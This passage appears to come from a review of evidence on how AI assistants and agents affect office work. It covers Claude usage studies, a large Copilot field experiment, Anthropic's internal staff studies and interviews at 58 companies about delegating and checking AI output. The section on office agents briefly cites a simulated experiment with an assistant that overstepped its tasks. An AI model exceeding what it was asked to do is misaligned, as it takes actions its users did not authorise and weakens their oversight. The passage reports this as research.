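Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. This fits the suggestion from the website experiment that people may respond to risk by using an assistant more carefully, even if they don't use it less often. This is weak evidence, because a contract would need a longer conversation than a to-do list even if users took no more care with it.

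The trend also changes at the highest level of stakes. Users substantially reworked the output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, while requests for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens oversight where it matters most. But asking what a contract clause means before signing is also a form of oversight, and probably a more useful one than rewriting the clause without understanding it.

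Users were slowed down in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those, both the user and Claude contributed to the problem, typically when a vague request led Claude to misread what the person wanted. Users usually tried to fix the problem themselves, and correcting Claude directly led to a productive outcome in 61.8% of cases. With a chatbot, the user sees the misreading before anyone else does, but if an agent had already emailed a client, a second email would be needed to correct the mistake.

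The researchers checked Claude's labels against their own on only ten public conversations for each measure. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched on all ten. Even on ten new conversations, a labeller that was right 80% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in nine. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions that worked well on the public conversations produced misleading categories on real ones.

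Anthropic could review the researchers' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings. It chose the groups, and says it picked ones it already had relationships with.

### Drafting and summarising with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Studies of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word, provide better evidence of how AI affects ordinary office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the largest field experiment with Copilot, in which 66 firms gave access to a random subset of 7,137 office workers. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

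In the second half of the six-month experiment, people who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work people did. In an earlier version of the analysis, with about 6,000 workers, users seemed to finish documents moderately faster but spent about as much time in meetings as before.

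According to the researchers, the difference arose because people can change how they handle email on their own, while everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it. Similarly, Copilot could help the manager write to the client faster, but the two would still have to find a day that suited both.

The experiment tested an assistant that drafts and summarises. A person read each draft and decided whether to send it, so the experiment did not measure how often an agent would move the wrong meeting, or how people would supervise an agent that could make that mistake. Microsoft has since added agents that carry out tasks, and the two hours should not be attributed to them.

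### Office agents that act

There is little independent evidence about these newer agents. The agent in the website experiment actually changed records, but its users were students and the records did not matter. Yan's experiment with an assistant that overstepped its tasks was also a simulation. This section covers no independent study of Copilot's agents or Claude Cowork comparable to the Copilot experiment, which had random assignment, thousands of workers and real correspondence.

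Companies' own records provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) separates chat from Cowork, but usage records can't show whether an email should have been sent. Anthropic has also studied its own staff, whose agents take part in Slack chats and schedule meetings. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. The company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools.

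The rise for individuals is more informative than the company's totals, because hiring better people can't explain it. But the models improved over the same period, and employees may have adopted new tools when they had more work to do. The count of processed contracts also gives no information about their terms.

With so much agent output to check, employees have turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, it may not be a problem for an agent to wait an hour for someone to read its email to a client.

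The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Agents may not be the reason, since a growing company might hold more meetings anyway.

A good trial of office agents would track the people who receive the agents' messages as well as the people who use the agents. If an agent saves a manager five minutes but four recipients each spend two minutes working out what has changed, the group loses three minutes, even though a study that timed only the manager would show a gain.

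### How 58 companies divide the work and the checking

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes how companies delegate work to AI, based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies, from law firms and hedge funds to manufacturers and truckers. All were Anthropic's customers, so the sample would not include companies that had tried Claude and given it up. Interviewees may also have been less critical of Claude because its maker was asking. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to be representative. The interviews can therefore show which arrangements exist, but not how common they are.

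Some companies moved staff to work that models could not do, including code review, judgment in sales and strategic decisions. Others gave one person a whole process that several people used to share. This avoids the misunderstandings that arise when work changes hands, but it can remove a check. For example, if a manager, an assistant and an account director all used to see a message before it went to a client, any of them could have noticed a competitor's name in it.

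*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that one company had an agent take over checking documents against its approval rules, and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Agents work well with written rules, as they did in Pochampally's tests. But a document can satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea, and the hiring cut doesn't show how many such documents the remaining reviewers catch.

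Another company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing and defending such queries. More immediately, an executive who can't read a query has no analyst to ask and no easy way to tell if it left out last month's refunds.

People can also end up checking AI output without having agreed to do it. Staff at one firm described "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that enthusiastic users sent to colleagues, including seven pages of instructions for the IT team. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese report on the interviews, says such a message may take seconds to send and more than ten minutes to understand. It also describes a chief investment officer who found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated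 assumptions.

Law firms kept some of the training that the company without junior analysts gave up. AI now drafts some of their documents, and Huxiu reports that junior lawyers review those drafts with senior ones. This uses a senior lawyer's expensive time, but the junior sees what an experienced reader questions before a document leaves the firm.
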